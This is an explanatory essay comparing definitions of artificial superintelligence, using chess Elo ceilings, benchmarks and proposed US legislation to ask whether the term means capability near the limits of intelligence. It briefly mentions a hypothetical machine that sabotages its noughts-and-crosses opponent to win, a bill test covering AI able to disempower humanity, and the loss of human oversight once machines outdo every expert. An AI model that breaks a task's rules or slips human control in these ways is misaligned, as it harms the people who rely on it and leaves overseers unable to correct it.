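# Does superintelligence mean capability near the limits of intelligence?

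## What counts as superintelligence and what a limit is

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, from scientific research and programming to planning and persuasion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Since then, several companies have made ASI their goal, and legislators in the United States have proposed banning it. However, this definition doesn't specify how much more capable than humans a system must be, and people who use the term set very different thresholds.

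Most writers use a human-relative definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to be far more capable than a person or a group of people. A few use a limit-based definition, which requires capability at or near the highest possible level. The two definitions would pick out the same systems if the best possible performance were only a little above human performance. If it is far above, there is a wide range of capability that exceeds every person and institution but falls far short of the limit, and systems in that range are superintelligent only under the human-relative definition.

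Whether superintelligence means capability near the limits of intelligence partly depends on how people agree to define the word. How high those limits are on different tasks is a question of fact.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also differ. AGI is a system about as capable as a human on most cognitive tasks, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the median human as the standard. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which opposes building such systems, uses the average person as the standard only for weak AGI. It defines full AGI as doing roughly all human intellectual work at expert level or better. Neither definition implies that a system is equally capable at every task. Today's models already outperform people at many things and fail at others, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman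 on many tasks.

### Four reference points on one line

Definitions of superintelligence measure a system against the median person, the best person, a large organised group, or the theoretical maximum. Chess allows all four to go on one line, because chess players have a common numerical scale, the Elo rating. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the formula predicts A's share of the points (a win is worth one, a draw half) as

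1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 75% of the game points, and one rated 400 above about 91%. Only rating differences matter, and only among players linked by games against each other or against common opponents. FIDE, the international chess federation, rates humans, while other bodies rate chess programs ("engines") against one another. The ratings look alike, but as *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) notes, an 1800 from one pool isn't equivalent to an 1800 from another.

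The median human's chess rating shifts by hundreds of points depending on which humans are counted. A beginner who knows the rules would have a FIDE rating of about 1000, according to *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess engine, but many people don't know the rules. For online players, a contributor to the forum thread *Chess.com Rating Distribution* reported a median of about 400 for rapid games and an average of 620, though these figures are unofficial and come from a different rating pool. The average club player is rated about 1800 in *Statistical analysis of chess games* (2023).

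The best human chess player is Magnus Carlsen. According to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*, he had 2804 points on FIDE's December 2026 list and was the only player above 2800. Across many fields, "the best human" could mean either the best individual overall or the top specialist in each field. Nobody is both the best chess player and the best biologist, so a system could beat any individual overall without beating the top specialist in each field. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system that only equalled human experts, but across a broad set of tasks, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

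Chess lets us compare a large group with a top individual. In spring 2025, more than 143,000 people voted on moves against Magnus Carlsen in an online game of freestyle chess, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. The crowd forced a draw by repetition after 32 moves (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). A year earlier, about 70,000 people had played the former world champion Viswanathan Anand and lost by checkmate (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). Two games are very little evidence, but they suggest that the crowd plays near the level of the best individual and not obviously above it.

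However, an open vote is a poor stand-in for an organised group. Genewein and colleagues mean the best that a well-coordinated group could achieve if it could recruit from the whole human population, whether through its most capable member or through a team of the ideal size. By that definition, the group can never do worse than the best person. It would be only slightly better than the best person at chess, but far better at designing an airliner, where thousands of specialists can divide the labour.

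Perfect play, the theoretical maximum in chess, means never making a move that turns a won position into a drawn one or a drawn position into a lost one. Nobody knows what rating a perfect player would have, but the computer scientist Kenneth Regan gives an argument that bounds it in his course notes, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He calls a strategy "top-class" if it can expect at least a quarter of the points against every possible opponent. He finds it plausible that the best current engines meet this test, given enough thinking time and a little randomness in their choices (without the randomness, an opponent who knew the program could steer towards its known errors). If the engine Stockfish 17 meets it, no opponent can expect more than 75% of the points against it. By the Elo formula, a 75% score corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191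 points. Regan rounds this to 200, which puts the highest possible rating in the 3800s, and he allows 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range.

The weak point is the premise, since nobody has a perfect player to test Stockfish against. Regan's data cannot help much, because he says his measurements become noise above about 3100. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, the journalist and ChessBase co-founder Friedel (2026) reaches about 4000 by a looser argument. He thinks chess is a draw with correct play, and guesses that a player rated 4000 could always hold the draw. Any such number has a further problem, because a player can also raise a rating by luring weaker opponents into mistakes, so two players who never err could still have different ratings.

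The ceiling of a task is the best performance any system could reach on it, and a system is optimal when it performs at the ceiling. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the ceiling. In chess, headroom is between 700 and 1,200 points if Regan's range is right and is on the same scale as Carlsen's rating. By the formula, Carlsen would then score between 2% and 0.1% of the points against an optimal player.

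The second "if" matters because, according to *Giraffe*, humans and computers have played too few official games against each other to convert accurately between their rating pools. In February 2026, the engine testers' post *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) listed Stockfish 18 at 4103, apparently above the ceiling, but that rating comes from 562 programs playing freestyle chess among themselves.

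With that caution, the history of engines shows the disputed band. In 2015 the best engines stood above 3200, by *Giraffe*'s estimate, and Carlsen at 2853. An engine with such a lead would take nearly nine points in ten from the best human alive, and yet on Regan's range it would still be 300 to 800 points short of perfect play. A human-relative bar for chess lets that engine through and a strict limit-based bar keeps it out. (No chess engine is a superintelligence on either reading, since the term requires breadth.)

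Intelligence as a whole has no rating based on a pool of players. The usual theoretical substitute is the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. AIXI, the agent that maximises this score, marks the top of the scale. Human positions on the scale also shift, because people perform better with better tools, so Genewein and colleagues give their hypothetical experts the technology of 2010.

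### Physical limits, mathematical limits and ceilings

Writers on this subject use the word "limit" for three different things, and an argument that holds for one often fails for another.

Physics limits how much computing a machine can do. No signal travels faster than light. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information, Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a finite region with finite energy can hold. These limits do not determine how well a machine uses its computing power. Researchers therefore speak of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) similarly argues that large advances towards AGI would remain possible even after hardware had reached its physical limits.

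Mathematical limits would apply even to a computer with unlimited speed and memory. No program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop (the halting problem). Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. AIXI is itself incomputable, so real systems can only approximate it from below.

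Complexity theory falls between physics and logic. It studies problems that a program could in principle solve, but the computation required may grow so fast with the size of the problem that no physical machine would finish. Genewein and colleagues note that many of these results concern the worst case, and that approximate methods often do well in practice with a fraction of the computation.

A task's ceiling is the best performance possible on it, whatever computer is used. An attentive child can reach the ceiling at noughts and crosses. In weather forecasting, gaps and errors in the measurements limit any forecaster's accuracy, however much computing it has. Chess shows how the three senses of limit differ. Its ceiling is perfect play, which is mathematically possible to calculate because the rules generate a finite number of positions. But there are so many positions that no existing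 computer comes close to calculating it.

The claim that "the limits are very far away" can therefore be true of computing and false of a particular task. A system near the limits also need not be able to do everything, because some experiments run only as fast as the organism or economy under study, and building things takes time and energy. Genewein and colleagues concede that their list of limits gives little help in predicting whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing.

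### Benchmarks and capability thresholds

Outside chess, researchers mostly compare AI systems by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark's top score can differ from the limit of the skill it tests. For instance, one of Regan's measures of chess play is the share of a player's moves that match a reference engine's first choice. Strong engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time at the search depths he uses, so a player could score 100% by copying one engine's preferences, including its errors.

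A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government says extra safeguards are needed. It is usually defined by something a system could do, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack, rather than by how the system compares with people in general or with the maximum possible ability. The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, and one of its four categories covers terms that refer to dangerous capabilities.

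### What a forecast or a ban covers

The researcher Tom Davidson modeled how fast AI might advance, and *ASI as the New God* (2024) reports his conclusion that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. In that account, AGI can perform about 100% of a human professional's cognitive tasks, and superintelligence surpasses humans at about 100% of cognitive tasks. The forecast is therefore about AI going from matching people to exceeding them, and someone who takes superintelligence to mean a system near the limits of the possible will read it as a much stronger prediction than Davidson's definition supports.

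A ban would give the difference legal force. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public that day, but a summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out two alternative tests. A system counts as superintelligence if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also counts if it could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, which is in effect a capability threshold. Individuals who break the prohibition would face up to 20 years in prison.

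The first test compares a system with people, and it sets a very low bar. A system that only matches people passes, so the test covers what Genewein and colleagues call AGI. The summary doesn't specify which people the system must match or across how broad a range, and a prosecutor might try to apply the test to products already on sale. Under a limit-based reading of the same title, a company could build a system that outperformed every research institute and argue that it was nowhere near optimal. Nobody could readily prove the company wrong, because nobody can compute how close a system is to the theoretical maximum.

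*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls this general hazard "governance misspecification". It occurs when a law regulates a term as a proxy for what lawmakers care about, but the term doesn't match that concern or stops matching it as the technology changes. One of the paper's examples is American export control. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to revise that number six times within a decade, and the controls still grew steadily worse at keeping computing power from the country's adversaries.

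## Definitions that require exceeding every person

A system that only matches people counts as superintelligence under the summary of the Sanders–Casar bill. Most writers instead require a system to outdo the best human, usually by a wide margin, at nearly every kind of mental work.

The best reason to define superintelligence as exceeding every person is that people lose a form of control when a machine passes that bar. As long as somebody is better than the machine at a task, that person can find its mistakes and take over from it. Once the machine outdoes every specialist at almost everything, people can still check answers that are easier to check than to find, such as a mathematical proof, but nobody can correct its judgment by knowing more than it does. This loss happens even if the machine is far below the limits of what is possible. The bar is also practical to test, because the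 best chemists and negotiators can attempt the same tasks as the machine, whereas nobody has an optimal chemist to compare it with.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's intellect

The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition of this kind in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In it, an ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

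Good's argument for an intelligence explosion works only if the first ultraintelligent machine falls well short of the limits of intelligence, because a machine already at the limits could not design a better one. Two of his other remarks would also make no sense if "ultraintelligent" meant close to the best mind that physics allows. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He also wrote that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human and suggested, with an exclamation mark, that some whales might be ultraintelligent.

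Nick Bostrom used the term that became standard in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. "Practically" allows exceptions that Good's "all" did not. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he argues that they aren't intellects and that they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

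Bostrom discussed physical limits in the 1998 paper, but not as part of the definition. He mentioned the Bekenstein bound only to explain why computing power cannot grow exponentially forever, and he expected the growth trend to become unreliable long before it met an absolute limit. His case for superhuman AI in the first third of this century rested on hardware roughly equal to a human brain, whose processing power he put between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. The lower figure came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who scaled up from the computation performed by the retina. For the higher figure, Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, about 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. He estimated that supercomputers would reach those speeds between 2004 and 2024.

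Bostrom kept adjusting his wording. In his answer to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), superintelligence "vastly outperforms the best human brains". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, it is an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in nearly every domain that matters. Read literally, "humans" could mean typical humans, but elsewhere in the book he compares superintelligence with the best current human minds.

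The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. Bostrom pointed out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. A human-like mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, perhaps as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

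Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence is hard to reconcile with his 1998 exclusion of companies. The two are consistent if the trouble with companies is that they are slow and badly integrated, since a better organised group might overcome that. But *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, gives an example of a company reacting quickly. A shop that keeps an employee ready to stop thieves reacts about as fast as a person protecting their own chewing gum. However, the company worked out its procedures months or years earlier, so the quick reaction involves no new problem-solving by the organisation.

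### Beating everyone, with and without a margin

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) classifies AI systems by performance and generality, on a scale that leaves out the words "far" and "greatly". According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, while competent, expert and virtuoso systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. A "superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans, and one that does so across a wide range of tasks counts as artificial superintelligence. A narrow system such as Stockfish can be superhuman without being artificial superintelligence.

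A percentile records only rank, so the scale can't distinguish between systems that outperform 100% of humans. An engine one Elo point above Magnus Carlsen and a player who never errs would both be at Level 5 in chess, although perhaps 1,200 points separate them. Level 5 is also an easier test than Good's or Bostrom's, because a system can pass it by only slightly beating the best person at each task. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, does require a large margin. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he defines AGI as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond it.

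In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering problem. The definition covers only problems where it is possible to improve substantially on human performance. Prediction means working out what will happen, and steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome.

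In an online supplement to the book, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence with engines. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn other kinds of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares count anything that does the work of intelligence as intelligent, whatever it is made of. The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than any individual, and Stockfish steers chess games better than any individual, but each does so in only one narrow area.

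Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their definition to problems on which human performance can be improved, and they take that performance as the baseline. If superintelligence meant near-perfect performance everywhere, it would not matter how much room for improvement people had left. In another supplement, *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, they accept that a superintelligence could run into limits and bottlenecks and still vastly outdo people. They point out that human intelligence has many limitations too, yet people reached the moon and left chimpanzees far behind.

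### Why noughts and crosses needs its own clause

Yudkowsky and others had worked out a more explicit rule in *Superintelligent*, a wiki article from 2016. They graded a machine's performance in a domain, meaning a class of problems, on five steps:

- *Subhuman*: worse than most people.
- *Par-human*: about as good as most people, better in some places and worse in others.
- *Weakly superhuman*: better than everyone most of the time, and better than most people all of the time.
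- *Strongly superhuman*: better than everyone by a significant margin.
- *Optimal*: nothing could do better.

Chess programs have reached most of these levels. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997 but lost one of the six games, was weakly superhuman at best. The engines of 2015, rated about 350 points above Magnus Carlsen, were strongly superhuman. A program that played perfectly would be optimal.

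Under the article's rule, a superintelligence must be either strongly superhuman or optimal in each cognitive domain. The rule accepts optimal performance so that a machine can qualify in games like noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) by playing perfectly. A careful child can learn never to lose at this game, and no machine can beat that child, because correct play by both sides always ends in a draw. If the rule demanded strongly superhuman play in every domain, this one game would disqualify every possible system, however capable it was elsewhere.

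The word "optimal" can make the rule look like a limit-based definition, but a little notation shows where it applies. For some domain, let h be the best human performance, c the ceiling, and m the margin that counts as significant. A system performing at level s passes in that domain if

s ≥ h + m, or s = c.

When the headroom c − h is at least the margin m, a system can meet the first condition without reaching the limit. In chess, the headroom is perhaps 700 to 1,200 Elo points. If 300 points counts as a significant margin, a system passes at 300 points above Carlsen and may still be 400 to 900 points below the limit. So the rule requires a system to reach the limit only when human performance is already so close to it that the headroom is smaller than m, which makes the first condition impossible.

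Taken literally, this definition gives an odd result when the best human is close to the ceiling but not at it. Suppose the best human forecaster scores 95 out of 100 on some task, the ceiling is 97, and a significant margin is 5 points. A system scoring 96.9 beats every human and has almost nothing left to gain, but it is neither optimal nor ahead by a significant margin. A sensible fix is to read "optimal" as "so near the ceiling that no significant gain remains". Yudkowsky and Soares's later definition avoids the problem by excluding such tasks, but a system that blundered at noughts and crosses could then still count as a superintelligence.

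Both versions require someone to know where the ceilings are, which takes research for tasks such as long-range weather forecasting, where chaos limits everyone. The ceiling also depends on where the task's boundaries are drawn. The 2016 article notes that a machine with a strong goal of winning at noughts and crosses in the real world might sabotage its opponent. Such a machine has plenty of room to improve on a child, but only by breaking the rules.

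### Knowing better than the machine

The same article uses the idea of efficiency relative to humans to describe what dealing with a superintelligence would be like. A system is epistemically efficient relative to people if they cannot predict the direction of its mistakes. For example, its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun may be wrong, but nobody could predict that it will be about 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light. The system would already have taken their lightness into account.

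Instrumental efficiency applies the same thought to plans. Let U stand for how well an outcome serves the system's goals, and suppose somebody predicts that the system will follow plan π₀. If people can see another plan, π₁, with a higher expected value of U,

E[U | π₁] > E[U | π₀],

then the prediction is probably wrong. The system might not choose π₁ either, since there may be a better plan that nobody has thought of, but it is unlikely to settle for one that people can see is worse.

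Financial markets have this property to some degree. Hardly anyone without inside information can say six months ahead that Microsoft's shares will rise by 20%, because investors who knew it would buy now and push up the price. In their supplement on prediction and steering, Yudkowsky and Soares mention the exception of Warren Buffett, who made twelve billion dollars in six years by investing in Bank of America while it was in trouble in 2011. But he out-predicted the market on one company among a huge number.

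None of this makes a market price correct. An efficient price can turn out badly wrong, and the claim is only that people couldn't have known in which direction. The same holds for a machine. If Carlsen and Stockfish disagree about a move, Stockfish is almost certainly right, and yet a perfect player might refute them both. Efficiency relative to humans is a strong condition and still says nothing about how far the system is from the best possible. (The 2016 article sets the test against every human group as well as every human, which makes it harder to pass, since a group often knows more than any of its members.)

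Yudkowsky and his co-editors then state that superintelligences are bounded if physical law is roughly what physicists now believe. A superintelligence would not be infinitely fast or all-knowing, and it could not bring about every outcome somebody can describe. The editors add that bounded does not mean small, since a supernova is not infinitely hot but a flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone inside one. The essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* treats the human level as a "minor pit stop" on the way to the highest intelligence physics allows. On this view, a machine becomes superintelligent after it passes the human level and before it reaches the limit.

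### Statements and bills

Public texts that explain the word "superintelligence" at all mostly require it to exceed every person. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI safety, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The call doesn't define the term, but a paragraph of context above the signatures describes AI companies' goal as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A signatory used the same words in Asia Times and contrasted such systems with "merely smarter tools".

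That wording is close to Bostrom's 1998 definition. It requires machines to exceed all humans by a significant margin but allows a few exceptions. It does not mention the limits of intelligence.

A March 2026 draft bill from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, which would pause the construction of AI data centres, quotes the call without its context among the findings that justify the pause. The vagueness does little harm there, because the pause applies to buildings, and the bill defines an "artificial intelligence data center" by its structures and equipment.

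The definition of superintelligence matters much more in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and Sanders's office has described the bill's target in several ways. Its summary covers systems that match or exceed human performance. A statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* refers to "AI systems that surpass human intelligence". The press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the aim as stopping companies from building "machines humans cannot control". The first wording would ban a system exactly as good as people at everything, but the second would not. Under the third, the system's ability would matter only to the extent that it affected whether humans could control it.

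Differences like these would matter in court. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that courts in many jurisdictions read a legal term by its widely shared ordinary meaning. For superintelligence, that meaning is probably something well beyond human, so a judge going only by the bill's title might well expect a higher bar than the one in the summary. The review also collects tests for a good legal definition, which should cover neither too much nor too little and be easy to understand and apply. "Significantly outperform all humans" covers fewer systems than "match or exceed", but somebody has to decide what counts as significant.

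### Calculators, vague words and better equipment

Every definition in this family requires breadth. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person, but it doesn't qualify because it can't do tasks in other domains. Systems that outperform everyone at a large and growing number of tasks are harder to classify, because it is unclear how many tasks count as "virtually all."

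Yudkowsky and Soares answer part of this complaint in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* If one sister composes better music and the other writes better novels, there is no obvious way to say which is smarter, but if one is better at one thing and the other at two thousand, it is silly to insist they are equally smart. This shows that "smarter" can be meaningful without a single scale of intelligence. It doesn't settle where the line falls, because the number of things somebody is good at depends on how the list divides them, and writing could be listed as one skill or fifty. A system might also beat everyone at 97 of 100 listed skills while the missing three were keeping to a plan for a month, noticing its own mistakes and learning on the job. By a simple count it would pass, though it could hardly run a company. This is tolerable in a philosopher's description of a distant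 possibility, but it is a serious defect in a statute that carries a prison sentence.

"Greatly" has a similar problem because it has no unit. Good half-seriously offered one. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times that, or 10^17 pounds. But this unit measures a machine's value to people, and a machine far smarter than everyone could have little or negative value if it worked against them.

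Chess skill is measured on the Elo scale, and prediction skill can be measured in bits. A forecaster assigns probabilities to possible outcomes and earns a score equal to the logarithm of the probability given to the one that occurs. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the only rule that rewards honest probabilities and gives the same total however one splits a question into smaller ones. If one forecaster regularly gives 80% to the outcomes that occur and another gives them 40%, the first is ahead by one bit per question, since log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1. Steering events toward a goal has no such common score, because two equally skilled generals may be trying to bring about opposite results.

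A more ambitious attempt comes from the preprint *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025). Its top level, superintelligence, uses teams of experts as the comparison, but the method would work just as well with individuals. It sorts tasks into families. For each family it takes the machine's average score minus the experts' average, and divides by the standard error of that difference:

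margin = (machine's average − experts' average) / (SD / √n),

where SD is the standard deviation of the differences from task to task and n is the number of tasks. A family counts as won if the margin reaches a threshold, for example 2, and the share of families won gives the coverage. This turns "virtually all" into a percentage.

The formula doesn't give "greatly" a precise meaning. Suppose a machine is better by 1 point on average, with an SD of 10. On 25 tasks the standard error is 2, so the margin (the average advantage divided by the standard error) is 0.5 and the machine fails. On 400 tasks the standard error is 0.5, so the margin is 2 and the same machine passes. The formula measures how sure the tester can be that the machine is better, and with enough tasks a tester can be sure of even a trivial difference. Dividing by the SD alone would give 0.1 in both cases, which does measure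 the size of the advantage, but somebody would still have to choose how large a figure counts as "greatly".

The choice of definition matters less if an argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads, is right. AI systems already produce prose and computer code orders of magnitude faster than any person. MIRI sees no reason for that advantage to vanish when a system can do everything the smartest people can do, so it expects such a system to be drastically ahead on speed and working memory from the start. If so, few systems would ever be just above the best human, the range where it is unclear whether a system counts as superintelligent. The argument is convincing for tasks where speed decides the outcome, but weaker where progress depends on judgment or slow experiments. Abilities may also not all reach the human level at the same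 time.

A different critic accepts that such systems may come but objects to calling them superintelligent. On this view, a mind with faster processing, more memory, tireless work and instant copying does the same kind of thinking as ours with more resources. Bostrom's definitions allow for such a mind. He wrote in 1998 that the term leaves open how the system is built, and his speed superintelligence is a human-style mind with better equipment. In the Edge essay, he also predicted advantages in architecture and learning algorithms, which he thought might prove more important than speed or memory.

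Even if the critic is right about the name, the threshold would stay the same, because these definitions test what a system can do. The complaint matters more for oversight. If a machine only takes steps that a person could follow, people could in principle retrace its reasoning and find the errors. But a machine that does a year's worth of thinking every 32 seconds would produce about 900 years of reasoning during the checkers' first eight-hour day.

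## Definitions that require exceeding large groups of experts

A machine can outdo every individual scientist and still be less capable than a laboratory of scientists. Some definitions therefore compare a superintelligence with organised groups of people, and others set a numerical margin by which it must exceed the best individuals.

### Tens of thousands of experts with the tools of 2010

Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This is far above their standard for AGI, which is about the median human level.

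They chose groups partly because a single ASI might consist of millions of copies of one program working in parallel, and it is hard to say whether that is one mind or many. If an ASI has to outperform a large group of experts, the answer makes no difference.

One definition compares an ASI with an imagined group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field or a large company. The group spends ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. An ASI must reliably do better than this group, and it should also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". If the group has 20,000 members, it puts in 200,000 person-years, and the ASI has to beat the result in about one year.

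Without the date, people could reach ASI level on any task by first building an ASI and giving it the task, so no ASI could ever outperform the people who owned one. Genewein and colleagues think their imaginary group, starting from 2010, could not build an ASI in ten years. Their view is supported by the fact that all the world's AI researchers together started from that point and had not built one by 2020.

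Although the date is fixed, the bar gets easier to clear each year, even for systems that are no cleverer than their predecessors. A machine trained on recent text can use discoveries that the experts of 2010 would have to make themselves. In 2013, for example, the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. A current model can draw on the published proof, while the imaginary group has to find one from scratch. Testers could use only unsolved problems, but the machine would still benefit from everything else people have learned since 2010.

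For other tasks, the tools of 2010 make the bar very high. Without tools, a large group would probably play chess only a little better than Magnus Carlsen. But by 2010 chess engines were already stronger than every grandmaster, so the group could spend ten years improving one. An ASI would then have to beat the best engine that tens of thousands of experts could build, and it may not be possible to play much better than that.

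### When people can no longer help

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition they call "human obsolescence". Let P(S) be how well a system performs alone and P(S + H) how well it performs together with a large group of people. The system would count as an ASI once

P(S + H) ≈ P(S),

so that human help no longer made a difference.

They rejected this definition partly because it might be much harder to meet. People might go on adding something useful long after the system had overtaken every human group. Chess seems to have gone through such a stage, because people working with engines could still beat engines playing alone for some years after engines overtook the grandmasters. They also objected that the name could mislead readers into thinking people would be obsolete. Even if nobody could improve the system's thinking, somebody would still have to use it to produce things that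 people find worthwhile.

One practical advantage of the rejected definition is that a tester could apply it using living people, by running the same system with and without a team of helpers. The definition that was kept requires a team that knows only what people knew in 2010, which nobody can recruit.

Even this stricter standard would not require a system to be near the limits of intelligence. A grandmaster probably adds little or nothing to the best chess engines today, yet Kenneth Regan estimates that those engines could still be up to about 200 Elo points short of perfect play.

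### Separate settings for people and time

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the researcher Richard Ngo proposed a way to vary the size of the group of experts and the time they have for each task. He called a system a t-AGI if it does better than most human experts at most kinds of mental work when the experts have time t per task. A one-second AGI has to beat people at tasks such as recognising objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI at exams and most tasks in office jobs, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or making new scientific discoveries. Ngo thought that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs.

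Ngo defines a (t,n)-AGI as a system that outperforms any group of n people working together on a task for time t. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year. In this notation, Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence is roughly a (10 years, tens of thousands)-AGI, with extra conditions on tools and speed.

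Ngo's bar represents 40,000 times as much effort (eight billion person-years compared with 200,000), but it isn't higher on every task, because people and time aren't interchangeable. Suppose a research problem takes ten year-long experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A group with ten years can finish the series, but all of humanity can't finish it in one year. If the problem instead splits into millions of independent parts, humanity has the advantage.

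Ngo doesn't think tasks longer than a year matter much. He argues that people can almost always break them into parts that don't require a full view of the task, citing the proof of Fermat's last theorem as one example. This is doubtful, at least in mathematics, because finding the right way to break up a problem is often the hardest part of solving it. One reader pointed out that learning a profession takes years. If a system could do every existing job but couldn't learn new ones, people would still have a role in the economy as new professions appeared.

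Another reader cited the physicist Ed Witten, who could use intuitions built up over many years to answer, in one second, many questions about string theory that were far beyond the AI of the time. Ngo replied that questions chosen from one expert's own research aren't a fair sample. He added that the time limit applies only to people, and that the AI may take as long as it likes. Taken literally, this rule would let a machine pass even if it needed a century to outdo humanity's one-year effort. Ngo expects such cases to be rare, because a system that can do a task at all should almost always be able to do it with a negligible share of the world's computing power.

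DeepMind's condition on speed rules out the slow machine. But Ngo's definition doesn't set a date for the technology humans may use, so the loophole reappears there. Once AI developers are within a year of building a superintelligence, humanity might do best by spending its year building one.

### Twice as far ahead

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares ASI with individuals again, but gives a size for the lead. The project is a forecasting group, and its model simulates how quickly AI could take over the work of improving AI. It tracks five main milestones:

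- *Automated Coder*: an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher*: an AI that can also match the project's best researcher at "research taste", which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.
- *Superintelligent AI Researcher*: an AI whose lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median researcher.
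- *Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI): an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- *ASI*: an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI in the plots of its August 2026 update, while Genewein and colleagues use the word for a system at the median human level. Two forecasts of "AGI by 2030" could therefore be about very different systems, one comparable to an ordinary office worker and the other to the best specialist in every field.

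The AI policy researcher Helen Toner has complained that people interpret phrases such as "virtually all" very differently. She would prefer people who expect radical change to describe concrete milestones, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. The AI Futures Project instead puts a number on "virtually all". Its forecasters imagine dropping an AI into the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. To count as a TED-AI, it must then be able to fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It needn't do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI computing power. An ASI must be able to automate the same 95% at the higher standard.

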